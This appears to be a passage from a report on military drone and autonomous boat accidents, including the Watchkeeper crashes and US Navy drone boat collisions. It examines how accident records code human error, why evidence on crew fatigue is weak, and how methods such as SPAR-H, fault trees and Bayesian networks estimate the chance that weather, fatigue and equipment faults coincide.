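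The interface made things worse. The emergency cards ran to 265 pages, compared with 80 for an Army helicopter, and the second pilot had trouble finding the right card quickly. A caution that some airspeed readings had failed came with an instruction to land as soon as possible. The more serious warning, that all of them had failed, came with instructions to manoeuvre gently and check whether the crew could still control the aircraft. In the last few minutes, warnings arrived faster than the crew could acknowledge them.

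By then the crew could not have saved the drone. The pilot of a crewed aircraft could usually have levelled the wings, set a safe power and ignored the false airspeed, but Watchkeeper's crew could not because it has no manual flying mode. The drone accepted no commands during its emergency manoeuvres. The crew did keep it over the sea.

The human checks also depended on each other, because one person was the commander, the first pilot and the officer who authorised the flight. Specialists from the RAF Centre of Aviation Medicine warned that someone who plans a flight and then approves it may overlook the same thing twice. The expected landing time had slipped past 11:00, and nobody discussed how the worsening weather might affect the later landing.

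Fatigue was not one of the five main topics these specialists examined, which were authorisation, pressure, use of the forecast, communication and responses to warnings. The crew had started work at about 6:30 a.m. for an earlier briefing than usual, and early starts shorten sleep in airline pilots. That is a reason to ask how the crew had slept, but it does not show that they were tired. The inquiry's own explanations, time pressure and a habit of waiting for warnings to clear, can account for the crew's decisions without fatigue.

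### The other Watchkeeper crashes

The Army lost another Watchkeeper in the same bay seven weeks later, on 24 March 2017, in fair weather. Morning Star's *IT glitch caused fourth army drone crash near Welsh village, report finds* says the drone had been in the air for 20 minutes, flown by Royal Artillery pilots under instruction from Thales. Investigators blamed a computer failure and found that inadequate training contributed.

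According to the defence publisher Janes, Richard Felton, a former head of the Defence Safety Authority, criticised Thales and the Ministry of Defence over the 2017 losses, saying that they did not fully understand how Watchkeeper worked and had made it too complex for its crews. Operators can hardly be expected to diagnose a system in a few minutes if its manufacturer does not understand it.

In the Aberporth crash of 13 June 2018, the computer malfunctioned and failed to register the landing, and the pilot then cut the engine. The drone hit a tree near a school. The drone was the fifth to crash of the 54 Watchkeepers that the ministry had bought, according to Forces News.

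Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 212135*, a user-written entry, gives the time of the crash as 4:56 p.m. The body clock generally promotes alertness at that hour, but the crew could still have been tired if they had been awake for a long time. In July 2019 the Ministry of Defence (2019) released a report on the crash with passages removed to protect personal data, relations with allies and a contractor's commercial interests. Readers of the public version therefore cannot tell whether the investigators looked into fatigue.

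Accidents years apart can also share a cause. According to the Defence Safety Authority, different sequences of events triggered the same flaw in the landing software of two earlier Watchkeepers. More thorough simulation might have revealed both sequences, and the inquiry into the February 2017 loss recommended such simulation for the whole system.

### The US Navy's drone boats

In August 2025, Reuters described two accidents that had happened that summer during US Navy tests off California. In the first, a crewed support boat was towing an autonomous boat built by BlackSea Technologies. The autonomous boat suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers picked him up, and he declined medical treatment.

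A few weeks later, in July, a drone boat stalled during another test. While officials tried to fix a software problem, a second drone boat hit the side of the stalled one, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. One boat was made by BlackSea and the other by its competitor Saronic.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and outside software that steered them. The interface may also have contributed, because an operator may not know which of the two programs is in control. The account gives no details of the human errors, which could have been anything from a wrong command to a missed warning.

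The towing accident shows how a safeguard can put people in danger. The support boat was there to help with the test, and its crew probably assumed that a boat under tow would not start moving by itself. In the collision, the first failure may have distracted people from the second boat, but Reuters did not establish who was watching that boat or whether anyone could have stopped it in time.

After the collision, the Pentagon paused a contract with L3Harris, another supplier of control software for the boats. As with Watchkeeper, different companies had built parts that had to work together, which makes it easier for a fault to arise between the parts without the companies noticing.

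Reuters did not attribute either accident to bad weather. The connection problems in other Navy tests that year do not show that a lost link caused the collision. The public account relies heavily on unnamed sources and does not cover the crews' sleep or working hours.

### Have investigators documented all three together?

No public investigation described so far documents fatigue, weather and malfunction together in one loss of control. The February 2017 inquiry comes closest, with strong evidence of weather and malfunction, but fatigue was not a main topic. The Nogales crash and the first Patriot shootdown both happened in the early hours and involved equipment faults, but investigators did not name fatigue as a cause of either.

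An accident that combined fatigue, weather and malfunction may be described in one of the many military accident reports that nobody has searched for this combination, or in one that remains secret. To confirm such a case, investigators would need records of the crew's sleep and working hours over several days, as well as the weather and equipment data they usually collect. They would also need to show that fatigue changed what the crew did, because a misleading display, for example, can lead a tired crew and a rested one to make the same mistake.

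## What accident records say about human causes

Researchers have examined hundreds of military drone accidents for human causes but have seldom studied how those causes combine with weather or equipment faults. People contributed to between 17 and 79 per cent of accidents, depending on the study. Much of this variation comes from differences in aircraft and counting methods. Fatigue rarely appears in the records, although surveys found that it was common among Predator crews.

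The US military calls an accident a mishap and grades it mainly by cost and injury. In the early 2010s, a Class A mishap meant at least $2 million in damage, a death or a permanent total disability. The Air Force had 87 Class A mishaps with uncrewed aircraft in a decade, according to Military.com's *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025).

### The four tiers of HFACS

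Most of the studies use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell based on the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model. In this model, an organisation's safeguards are slices of cheese, their weaknesses are holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. *A Human Factors Analysis of USAF Remotely Piloted Aircraft Mishaps* (Taranto, 2013) describes the Pentagon's version of HFACS, which the Air Force requires its investigators to use.

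Unsafe acts are what someone did or failed to do shortly before the accident. They include errors of skill, judgement and perception, as well as deliberate violations. Preconditions are the circumstances behind the act, such as cloud, a poor display, distraction or bad crew communication. The supervision tier covers commanders and instructors who planned badly, trained people poorly or let a known problem continue. Organisational influences include budgets, written procedures and how the service buys and designs equipment.

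Each tier is divided into categories, about 20 in all, and each category into detailed labels called nanocodes. Investigators can attach several nanocodes to one mishap. The 88 human-error mishaps in Taranto's study had 573 nanocodes in total.

Investigators can record fatigue in several places in this scheme. They can record it as a precondition, either as an adverse physiological state or as inadequate rest, which counts as self-imposed stress. If the unit was flying too much with too few people, they may record only a high pace of operations, which is an organisational influence. A researcher who searches for one of these labels will miss cases recorded under the others.

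### One crash, coded twice

At 2:17 a.m. on 17 May 2011, a Predator carrying a Hellfire missile hit the ground short of the runway at Djibouti. It was returning early because of an oil leak. Low cloud and humidity obscured the view from its infrared cameras, and a navigation error put the commanded glide path about 420 feet too low. The pilot did not begin to climb away until the aircraft was about 20 feet above the ground.

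In *An Analysis of Human Causal Factors in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Accidents*, Oncu and Yildiz (2014) coded this crash and two others from the investigators' findings before looking at the investigators' codes. The table lists most of the findings for Djibouti.

| Finding | Tier | Investigators' code | Code from Oncu and Yildiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot did not mention altitude in the last five minutes | Unsafe act | Breakdown in visual scan | Procedural error, plus poor cross-monitoring by the crew |
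| The sensor operator recalibrated the camera during the descent and lost the picture for up to 40 seconds | Unsafe act | Task misprioritisation | The same, plus a decision-making error |
| Cloud, humidity and darkness left the crew with an unclear picture | Precondition | Vision restricted by weather | The same |
| The pilot watched course and glide path but not altitude | Precondition | Channelised attention | The same, plus task misprioritisation |
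| The pilot did not notice that the altitude readings disagreed | Precondition | None | Expectancy (seeing what one expects to see) |
| Instructors taught a 200-foot decision height instead of the pilot's own weather minimum | Supervision | Local training | The same, plus inadequate leadership |
| Air traffic controllers had given wrong altimeter settings before | Organisation | Informational support | The same |

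The HFACS coding traces the causes from the pilot's last five minutes back to the training school, which a verdict of "pilot error" would not do, but it has no category for the oil leak. El Safany and Bromfield (2025) argue in *A human factors accident analysis framework for UAV loss of control* that HFACS leaves out automation, manufacturing faults, and failures of systems and communications. This is only partly true of the Pentagon's version, which includes automation and communications equipment among its preconditions. Even so, its codes describe how equipment affected a person but don't record why the equipment failed.

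None of the findings that Oncu and Yildiz list concerns sleep, despite the early hour.

### How far coders agree

Oncu and Yildiz had no training in HFACS, so their exercise is a rough test of whether outsiders would code a mishap as the investigators did. The investigators had coded 19 findings across the three crashes. Oncu and Yildiz chose exactly the same codes for nine of them, partly the same for six and entirely different ones for four. They worked from the investigators' wording, so people who started from the raw evidence would probably agree with the investigators less.

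Taranto had two specialists recode 12 mishaps and measured agreement with a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that coders would make by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree on 80 per cent of items and would agree on 60 per cent by chance, kappa is 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The two specialists agreed perfectly with each other on the four tiers, but each scored only 0.53 against the original investigators. The three pairs scored between 0.59 and 0.84 on the 20 categories. Taranto suggests that the investigators differed from the specialists because a different person coded each mishap. The study did not analyse nanocodes because coders have historically agreed poorly on them.

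Disagreement of this kind changes which causes look most common. All 12 test cases came from the group that investigators had already attributed to human error, so they do not show how often coders would disagree about whether human error played any part. Investigators could classify a borderline case either way at that earlier stage, and Taranto did not measure how often that happens.

### The main studies side by side

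A 2003 Pentagon study attributed 17 per cent of drone failures to human factors and 11 per cent to communications. In 2006, Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable found human factors in 133 of 221 US military mishaps, or 60.2 per cent. According to Taranto, the 2006 study found them in 79 per cent of the Air Force's mishaps.

Other researchers looked at particular aircraft or services. Williams (2004) analysed each type of aircraft separately for the Federal Aviation Administration in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, and Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008) studied Predators in *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data*. For the Army, Feltman, Curry and Kelley (2018) published a five-year review, *Review of U.S. Army Unmanned Aerial Systems Accident Reports*, and Koch (2021) gave newer figures in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety*. Grindley, Phillips and colleagues (2024) used the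 broadest recent sample in *Over a decade of UAV incidents*, with reports from nine accident investigation organisations.

| Study | Period | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon study (2003) | Before 2003 | US military drones | Failures by cause | 17% human factors |
| Williams | 1989–2004 | 32 Hunter and 24 Shadow accidents (Army) | Reports, safety staff's opinions and own judgement | Human factors in 47% for Hunter, 21% for Shadow |
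| Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable (2006) | Ten years | 221 US military mishaps | HFACS | Human factors in 60% |
| Tvaryanas and Thompson | 1997–2005 | 95 Predator mishaps and incidents | HFACS | 51% crew-related |
| Taranto | 2006–2011 | 149 Predator and Reaper mishaps | HFACS | Human error in 59% |
| Oncu and Yildiz | 2010–2014 | 68 Navy mishaps and hazards | HFACS | 65% of causal factors human |
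| Feltman and colleagues | 2010–2015 | 288 Army accidents | Army investigators' findings | Human error in 24% |
| Koch | 2019–2021 | Army Shadow mishaps | Army cause categories | Human error in 40% |
| Grindley and colleagues | 12 years to 2024 | 77 accidents with medium or large drones | HFACS | Human factor in 55% |
| El Safany and Bromfield | 2015–2021 | 64 British accidents, mostly small non-military drones | First event in each accident | Design or manufacturing the main cause, at 34% |

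### Why the shares differ

Oncu and Yildiz counted 287 causal factors in the Navy's events, of which 186, or 65 per cent, were human. This is a share of factors, not accidents, so an event with eight human factors counts eight times as much as an event with one. Suppose four out of ten accidents each involve three human factors and one mechanical fault, and the other six each involve one mechanical fault. People would then have contributed to 40 per cent of the accidents but account for 55 per cent of the factors. Also, 46 of the Navy's 68 events were hazards (conditions that could have led to harm) rather than mishaps.

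Researchers also disagree about whose errors to count. Williams kept maintenance separate because mechanics are not part of the flight crew. Feltman and colleagues included it, and their 69 human-error accidents contain ten maintenance errors and seven fuelling errors. Without those 17, the share of Army accidents attributed to human error falls from 24 to 18 per cent. Thirteen more accidents involved poor planning or awareness, and in many of these the drone flew into high ground in the mountains of Afghanistan. In four cases, someone had left the cover on the airspeed probe before take-off. Much of what the Army calls human error therefore happened before anyone had spent hours at a screen.

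Tvaryanas and Thompson counted mishaps that involved crew members, which may be one reason their figure of 51 per cent for Predators is so far below the 2006 study's 79 per cent for the Air Force.

Bad design is harder to classify. An HFACS coder can list a poorly designed warning as an organisational influence, which makes it a human factor. El Safany and Bromfield put design and manufacturing in a separate category. They also define the cause of an accident as the first event in the sequence, so if a motor fails and the operator then mishandles the drone, the motor failure is the cause and the operator's mistake is only a contributory factor.

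Some of the differences between aircraft are real. A pilot standing beside the runway controlled the Army's Hunter during take-off and landing, using a control box like those for model aircraft. When the drone flew towards the pilot, left and right were reversed. Williams found that 47 per cent of the Hunter's 15 human-factors accidents happened during landing and another 20 per cent involved the same pilot's errors at take-off, a total of ten accidents. The smaller Shadow used a launcher and an automated landing system instead. Without those ten accidents, the Hunter would have had five human-factors accidents out of 22, or 23 per cent, almost the same as the Shadow's 21 per cent. The numbers are small, but the take-off and landing methods seem to account for most of the gap. The Shadow still had some accidents caused by failures of its landing system.

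Unreliable hardware lowers the share of accidents attributed to human error, even if people make just as many mistakes. If a fleet has 20 human-error accidents and 80 mechanical ones a year, the human share is 20 per cent. If engineers cut the mechanical accidents to 30 and the human-error accidents stay at 20, the share rises to 40 per cent. Feltman and colleagues attribute their low figure to frequent failures of the Shadow's engine and electronics, and they expected the human share to rise as the equipment matured.

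According to Koch, human error's share of Shadow mishaps rose from 17 per cent in the three years before fiscal 2019 to 40 per cent in the next three. Human-error mishaps per flying hour must also have risen, because the rate of Class B and C mishaps nearly doubled between 2017 and 2021. Better hardware therefore can't fully explain the larger share. Koch blames weak supervision and training. The fleet's flying time also fell by about 60 per cent, so operators may have had less practice.

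### Eight hours of sleep

The Army's accident database includes how long the people involved had slept, worked and flown in the previous 24 hours. Feltman and colleagues divided these figures into 15 groups by the source of the error and how sure investigators were of it. In nearly all the groups, average sleep was close to eight hours and average work time was under nine hours. The one clear exception was a group consisting of a single accident, whose three participants averaged 6.3 hours of sleep. Feltman and colleagues concluded that neither short sleep nor long shifts had contributed significantly.

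Surveys of Predator crews, by contrast, found chronic fatigue. Several explanations could account for the difference.

The Army personnel may really have slept better than the Predator crews, who worked rotating shifts. About two-thirds of the Army accidents happened in Afghanistan, most involved the Shadow, and 78 per cent took place in daylight. The Army figures also include people who fuelled or repaired the aircraft. This explanation is plausible, but it does not show that Army night flying was safe, which would require knowing how much of the flying took place at night.

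People may also overstate their sleep after an accident. A soldier who expects an inquiry has a reason to report a normal night, and some will not remember how long they slept. The median answer was exactly eight hours in 12 of the 15 groups, which suggests that many people gave a round or standard figure. Without sleep recordings, nobody can tell how accurate these reports were.

Even an accurate answer covers only one day, so it misses the sleep debt of someone who slept six hours a night for a week and then eight hours before the accident. Investigators recorded whether an accident happened by day, at night, at dawn or at dusk, but not which shifts people had been working, so eight hours of broken daytime sleep would look the same as eight hours at night. The reports also seldom describe what the person was doing just before the accident. Average flying time was mostly between one and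 two hours, long enough for a vigilance decrement to develop.

The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. Suppose 5 per cent of people in accidents had slept less than six hours. Short sleep would be associated with roughly five times the risk if only 1 per cent of people on uneventful flights had slept that little, but there would be no link if 5 per cent had. An average of eight hours can't distinguish these cases because it hides the few who slept little. Feltman and colleagues compare groups within the 69 accidents, but investigators cleared the individuals of error in only five. The people in the other 219 accidents, which the Army attributed to other causes, would have made a better comparison, but the review gives no sleep figures for them.

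The Army data provide reasonable evidence that few of these accidents followed a night without sleep, but weak evidence about chronic fatigue and almost none about boredom.

The other databases are not much clearer. None of the 186 human factors in the Navy data was inadequate rest or an adverse physiological state, though two concerned workload or the pace of operations. Oncu and Yildiz still name fatigue as a major reason for unsafe acts, but they base this on earlier research, including work on Predator crews, not on their own figures.

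Tvaryanas and Thompson found fatigue in the records of 48 crew-related Predator mishaps. They used principal component analysis, which finds groups of codes that tend to occur together. Four groups each linked one type of unsafe act to certain background conditions. Fatigue formed a separate group with no unsafe act attached. Fatigue may contribute to every kind of error, or investigators may have recorded it too inconsistently to show a pattern. The sample is too small to tell which explanation is right.

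Grindley and colleagues found that decision errors tended to occur alongside an adverse mental state. That HFACS category covers distraction and complacency as well as mental fatigue, so the link does not show that tired operators made bad decisions.

### What the records leave out

Mishap databases seldom include near misses. Taranto's sample starts at $20,000 of damage and the Army's at $2,000. An operator who nods off but wakes in time to turn the drone away from a hill causes no damage. The Navy's hazard reports include some of these events, but only if someone notices and reports them, which a sleepy crew may not do.

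Filing an accident under one heading hides its other causes. Koch describes a crew that loaded the wrong lost-link settings and did not point an antenna at the ground terminal. The aircraft then ran out of fuel and ditched. An analyst could classify this as a communications failure or a human error. In a count like the Pentagon's of 2003, which gives separate percentages for the two, either choice would leave out part of what happened.

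One of the Navy mishaps looked at first like a mechanical failure, because a heated throttle plate had stopped working in flight. The full coding listed that fault and eight human factors, including the design of the ice warning and training that had not taught crew members to recognise ice in the carburettor.

Evidence about an accident is sometimes missing or classified. *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* reports that the manufacturer of the lost Reaper thought a worn retaining ring was the most likely cause, but investigators could not confirm this because nobody could recover the wreckage. The database that Feltman and colleagues used omits some classified details, and Williams often had only a one-sentence description of an accident.

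Even a complete set of HFACS codes does not show whether the factors it lists depend on each other. To find out whether storms and tired crews tend to go together, an analyst would need to know how often crews were tired on stormy nights without accidents, and accident databases do not cover those nights.

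## Estimating the chance that failures coincide

Accident records leave out the times when nothing went wrong, so analysts can't use them to count how often a tired crew and a failing link coincide. Instead, they estimate each part separately, such as how often storms occur and how likely a tired operator is to respond wrongly, and then combine the estimates. The arithmetic is easy; it is harder to find credible numbers for human performance and to keep track of which failures make others more likely.

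### SPAR-H step by step

Human reliability analysis is the branch of engineering that estimates human error probabilities, the chance that a person fails at a defined task on one occasion. Many of its methods come from nuclear power, where regulators wanted to include operators' mistakes in the same calculations as pump and valve failures. SPAR-H, one of the simplest methods, appeared in 1995 under another name as a tool for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which published the current manual in 2005.

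In SPAR-H, the analyst first decides whether a task is a diagnosis (working out what is happening and what to do) or an action (carrying out a known step). The base error rate is 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action. The analyst then rates eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the interface, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier for the error rate, and multipliers above 1 raise it.

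Suppose a drone's picture freezes near the end of a night shift, and the operator has to work out whether the link has failed or the station's computer has crashed. The analyst rates the operator's fitness as degraded (5), the interface as poor (10) and stress as high (2), and everything else as normal. The multipliers come to 100, and 0.01 × 100 is 1, which would mean certain failure. One more adverse condition would push the "probability" above 1. When there are three or more adverse conditions, the manual therefore prescribes a correction:

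error probability = N × M / (N × (M − 1) + 1)

where N is the base rate and M is the product of the multipliers. Here that is 0.01 × 100 / (0.01 × 99 + 1), or about 0.50. The correction multiplies the odds of an error instead of its probability. The base odds are 1 to 99, and a hundred times that is 100 to 99, or roughly even. However many conditions the analyst adds, the result stays below 1.

Because the correction applies only when three or more conditions are adverse, high stress seems to make almost no difference to the estimate. With normal stress, only two adverse conditions remain, so the correction does not apply and the result is 0.01 × 50, also 0.50. If the analyst used the correction in both cases, high stress would raise the estimate from 0.34 to 0.50.

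The ratings also involve judgement. SPAR-H has a worse interface rating, "missing or misleading", with a multiplier of 50. A frozen picture that looks live could reasonably count as misleading, and that rating would raise the estimate from 0.50 to 0.83.

SPAR-H deals separately with one error leading to another. Suppose a pilot and a sensor operator each have a 0.01 chance of misdiagnosing a fault. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000 cases. But they look at the same screens and talk to each other, so the pilot's mistake makes the sensor operator's more likely. For moderate dependence, the manual puts the chance that the second person errs, once the first has, at

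(1 + 6P) / 7

where P is the second person's error probability taken alone. With P at 0.01 this is about 0.15, so both are wrong about 15 times in 10,000. The analyst chooses the level of dependence by asking whether the same crew performs both tasks, how close together they are in time and place, and whether any new information arrives in between. This covers one mistake that leads to another, but not a storm that both cuts the link and makes a mistake more likely.

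### Fault trees

A fault tree starts with an accident at the top and works down through its possible causes, which are joined by gates. An OR gate means any one of the causes below it is enough, while an AND gate requires all of them. A simple tree for losing a drone might have an OR gate with two branches. One branch is engine failure, and the other is an AND gate that joins a dropped link and a wrong response by the crew.

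If the events are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities at an AND gate. At an OR gate, the analyst multiplies the probabilities that each event does not happen and subtracts the result from 1. Fault trees are good at exposing single points of failure, because any event whose path to the top has no AND gate can cause the accident alone.

Multiplying probabilities at the AND gate can badly underestimate the risk, because it ignores any dependence between the dropped link and the wrong response. An analyst who knows about a common cause, such as a storm, can split the tree into a stormy branch and a clear one, with different probabilities in each. But ten such conditions, each present or absent, would require 1,024 branches, so many analysts use a Bayesian network instead, sometimes built from a fault tree. *Risk assessment of maritime autonomous surface ships collisions using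 an FTA-FBN model* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2024) combines the two methods for collisions between autonomous ships.

### A worked example with a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain conditions joined by arrows. An arrow from storms to link loss means the chance of losing the link depends on whether there is a storm. Each condition has a table giving its probability for every combination of the conditions that point to it.

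The network below has four conditions: the weather (W), the state of the link (L), crew fatigue (F) and the crew's response (R). Weather affects the other three, and fatigue also affects the response. The probability of any full combination is

P(W, L, F, R) = P(W) × P(L given W) × P(F given W) × P(R given W and F)

The inputs are invented for illustration. Storms affect 5 per cent of missions. The link fails on 0.5 per cent of clear missions and 20 per cent of stormy ones. Crews are fatigued on 20 per cent of clear missions and 60 per cent of stormy ones, because storms prolong shifts. When the link fails in clear weather, a rested crew responds wrongly 2 per cent of the time and a fatigued crew 5 per cent. In a storm, these figures rise to 10 and 30 per cent.

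The table applies these figures to 10,000 missions.

| Conditions | Missions | Link losses | Link losses with a wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, rested crew | 7,600 | 38 | 0.8 |
| Clear, fatigued crew | 1,900 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Storm, rested crew | 200 | 40 | 4 |
| Storm, fatigued crew | 300 | 60 | 18 |
| Total | 10,000 | 147.5 | 23.2 |

The link fails on 1.475 per cent of all missions, and the chance that the crew would respond wrongly to a lost link averages 3.57 per cent over the same missions. Multiplying the two gives about 5 joint failures per 10,000 missions, against 23 when the analyst accounts for the dependence between link failures and crew errors. Both averages are correct, but their product is too low because links tend to fail on the same nights that crews are most likely to respond wrongly.

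An analyst can't calculate the number of failures from the averages without knowing the dependence between link loss and wrong responses. The averages are consistent with any number from zero, if crews who would respond wrongly never lost their link, to almost 148, if crews responded wrongly to every link loss.

Fatigue accounts for only part of the gap. If crews were fatigued on 22 per cent of missions (the overall average) regardless of weather, the total would be about 16. The rest is because storms cut links and make it harder even for rested crews to respond correctly.

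Analysts can also use the network to infer the likely circumstances of an accident. Of the 23 failures, 22 happen in storms, although storms affect only one mission in 20. Fatigued crews account for about 80 per cent of the failures but fly 22 per cent of the missions. Fatigue did not cause all of their failures, since some of those crews would have responded wrongly even if rested. Resting every crew would prevent about half of the 23 failures, leaving 11.

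The example assumes that, in the same weather, the link is no more likely to fail with a tired crew than with a rested one. If tired crews mistype frequencies or forget to check an antenna, the network needs another arrow, from fatigue to link failure, and the total rises again.

### Simulating tired drone crews

A task-network simulation follows a mission minute by minute instead of adding up probabilities. The modeller divides the crew's work into tasks, such as changing course or checking an image, and gives each a range of durations and a chance of error. The computer picks values at random for one mission, records what happens and starts again. The modeller represents fatigue by making tasks slower or errors more likely.

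Walters and French (2005) used this approach in *Estimating the Effects of Crew Number and Crew Fatigue* to study the crews of tactical drones, which support troops on the battlefield. They varied crew size, shift rotation and fatigue over more than 400 simulated missions. When crews were smaller than recommended and more fatigued, mishaps rose by 33 per cent and the crews detected 11 per cent fewer targets.

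The 33 per cent increase combines the effects of the two changes, so it does not show how much came from fatigue. It is also a relative increase, so it does not give the mishap rate. Mishaps would rise by a third whether they went from 3 to 4 per 1,000 missions or from 30 to 40. Walters and French describe the predictions as statistically reliable because they ran so many missions. Running 4,000 missions reduces the effect of chance within the model, but it would not correct the model if it exaggerates how much fatigue slows an operator.

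Modellers can base some inputs on evidence. French, Wetteland and colleagues developed an algorithm for such simulations that estimates fatigue from long duty days and from short or broken sleep. Hunn and Heuckeroth, at the Army Research Laboratory, collected field data on Shadow crews' tasks to build a workload model. Such data can make a simulated shift realistic in length and pace, but dangerous mistakes by tired crews are too rare for a few shifts of observation to show how often they happen.

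Experiments with people allow a partial check. In *Crew Simulations for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Applications*, four two-person crews each flew three simulated missions of 8 to 10 hours. Their performance did not decline during missions or across mission days, although there were signs of trouble at night. This seems to be the 1998 Army experiment that Thompson and colleagues described. The results give some support to a model in which time of day matters, and less to one in which performance falls steadily with hours on duty. But eight people are too few to rule out a moderate decline, and the experiment did not test the combination of fewer operators and more fatigue that led to the 33 per cent figure.

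### Network models for marine vehicles

Researchers have published several Bayesian networks for autonomous ships and underwater vehicles, whose crews have a task similar to that of drone operators. *A risk model for autonomous marine systems and operation* (Thieme and Utne, 2017) models how well operators and an autonomous underwater vehicle work together. In its network of 24 conditions, fatigue depends on workload, mission length and shift pattern, and is one of eight influences on the operators' performance.

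Thieme and Utne had little accident data, so they filled in the probability tables from templates. A strong influence in its worst state gives a 0.90 chance that the condition it affects will be poor, and in its middle state a 0.05 chance. The network then takes a weighted average of these chances across influences. For example, the vehicle's autonomous performance depends equally on the reliability of its functions and its awareness of its surroundings. If awareness is low and reliability is medium, the chance of low performance is half of 0.90 plus half of 0.05, or 0.475.

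Thieme and Utne applied the network to a REMUS 100, a small survey vehicle that the Norwegian University of Science and Technology operates. Two operators had rated their working conditions on SPAR-H's scales when the laboratory had completed only 12 missions. The researchers converted these ratings into probabilities and took the other inputs from published reports or their own assumptions. The network gave a 28.5 per cent chance that the collaboration would be "inadequate".

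They then set one input at a time to its worst and best state.

| Input | Worst state: change in chance of adequate collaboration | Best state: change in the same chance |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of autonomous functions | Down more than 25% | Up 7.1% |
| Vehicle's awareness of its situation | Down more than 25% | Up 4.4% |
| Operators' training | Down 2.5% | Up 5.8% |
| Operators' experience | Down 2.2% | Up 5.3% |
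| Communication between operators | Down 0.2% | None |
| Mission length | Down 0.1% | None |

Long missions may still be harmful, even though mission length barely changes the model's result. The model gives human performance a weight of 35 per cent because the vehicle is highly autonomous, and mission length affects only fatigue, one of several influences on that performance. Thieme and Utne chose the weights themselves and say that no comprehensive data exist for deriving them. They take the strong effect of the vehicle's reliability as a sign that the model reflects the real world, but that effect mostly reflects the weights they chose.

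Because the model uses weighted averages, it also treats effects as additive, so low awareness and low reliability together raise the chance of poor performance by the sum of their separate effects. The model can't represent a fault that a tired crew would handle well in good conditions but badly in poor ones, the kind of combination that matters most when failures coincide. It also leaves out weather. Because a Bayesian network can't contain loops, the model can't show heavy workload making operators over-trust a system while distrust adds to their workload. System-dynamics models can simulate how such loops develop over time, but they need even more numbers.

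Thieme and Utne could not test the 28.5 per cent estimate against real missions. Logs existed for nine missions, and the single aborted one had no investigation report. "Inadequate collaboration" would also be difficult to count. A related network in *A Bayesian approach to risk modeling of autonomous subsea intervention operations* (2018) estimates the chance of aborting an operation, which a company could compare with its own records.

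Simulators can replace some of the guesswork. Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, had people in a simulated shore control centre take over an autonomous ferry to avoid a collision. In the network they built from the results, available time affected performance most, followed by task complexity and whether the operator had received a warning. Boredom had no significant effect by itself but did in combination with available time.

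An additive model would miss that combination. A bored operator with plenty of time can still become alert and act, while one with a few seconds cannot. Cheng and colleagues also found no significant effect of experience, which was among the strongest human influences in Thieme and Utne's network. The experiment shows how far a ranking based on experts' judgement can differ from one based on observed behaviour. It does not refute the earlier model, because running a survey mission requires more specialised knowledge than a single takeover. The experiment also did not measure sleep loss, and its collisions were virtual.

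### Do nuclear multipliers apply to drone crews?

The main objection to using SPAR-H for uncrewed systems is that its numbers describe people in nuclear control rooms. In *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, Boring and Blackman (2007) traced the numbers mostly to THERP, an older and more laborious nuclear method.

| Number in the example | Origin |
|---|---|
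| Base rate for diagnosis, 0.01 | Control-room staff diagnosing an abnormal event within 30 minutes |
| Poor interface, 10 | Choosing the wrong valve when labels are unclear |
| High stress, 2 | Skilled staff with a heavy workload on step-by-step tasks |
| Degraded fitness, 5 | Set slightly above the value in another general method, HEART |

None of these situations closely resembles a drone crew's work. The base rate assumes half an hour for diagnosis, and THERP treats a diagnosis within the first minute as certain to fail. Patriot crews in 2003 had about a minute, yet nine of the 11 targets they fired on were real missiles. SPAR-H avoids this absurd result by letting an analyst compare the time available with the time the task needs. But THERP's half-hour figure no longer supports a base rate adjusted this way.

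The value for fatigue has the weakest basis. In 1995, SPAR-H's developers found little evidence for different levels of fitness and chose a deliberately pessimistic multiplier of 25. The 1999 revision replaced it with two levels: "unfit", which means certain failure, and "degraded", which has a multiplier of 5. According to the manual, degraded fitness can result from long duty hours or from cold medicine that causes drowsiness, so the same multiplier covers both. The tests on Predator crews did not measure misdiagnoses, so they can't be used to check this multiplier.

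SPAR-H also has no adjustment for too little stimulation, a condition central to the work of many drone crews, whereas THERP raises the error rate for it. An analyst using SPAR-H would rate stress on a quiet night watch as normal, and could account for boredom only by choosing to include it in the general rating for fitness.

Multiplying these factors together could give the wrong result even if each multiplier were right. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the conditions may not be independent and that their effects may not multiply. A tired operator may find a poor display more stressful, so an analyst who applies penalties for fitness, interface and stress could count part of the same effect twice. *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers* (Takao, Takeda and Kitada, 2022) addresses this overlap. IDHEAS-ECA, a newer method from the US nuclear regulator,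 normally adds effects instead of multiplying them. Adding the increases in the SPAR-H example would raise the base rate 15-fold, to 0.15 instead of 0.50. The two methods use different multipliers, so this only illustrates how much the choice of formula matters. The regulator has paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to evaluate the technical basis for the newer formula.

Defenders of the method can reply that a commander rarely needs an exact error rate. To choose between improving the display and changing the roster, the commander only needs to know which would help more, and multipliers that are consistently too high or too low might still rank the options correctly.

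That works when every multiplier is wrong in the same direction and by about the same amount, but the ranking of the multipliers changed between versions of SPAR-H. In the 1995 version, unfitness multiplied the error rate by 25 and a poor interface by at most 5, so an analyst would have advised the commander to let the crew sleep. In the 2005 version, the figures are 5 and 10, so the analyst would recommend a better display for the same crew.

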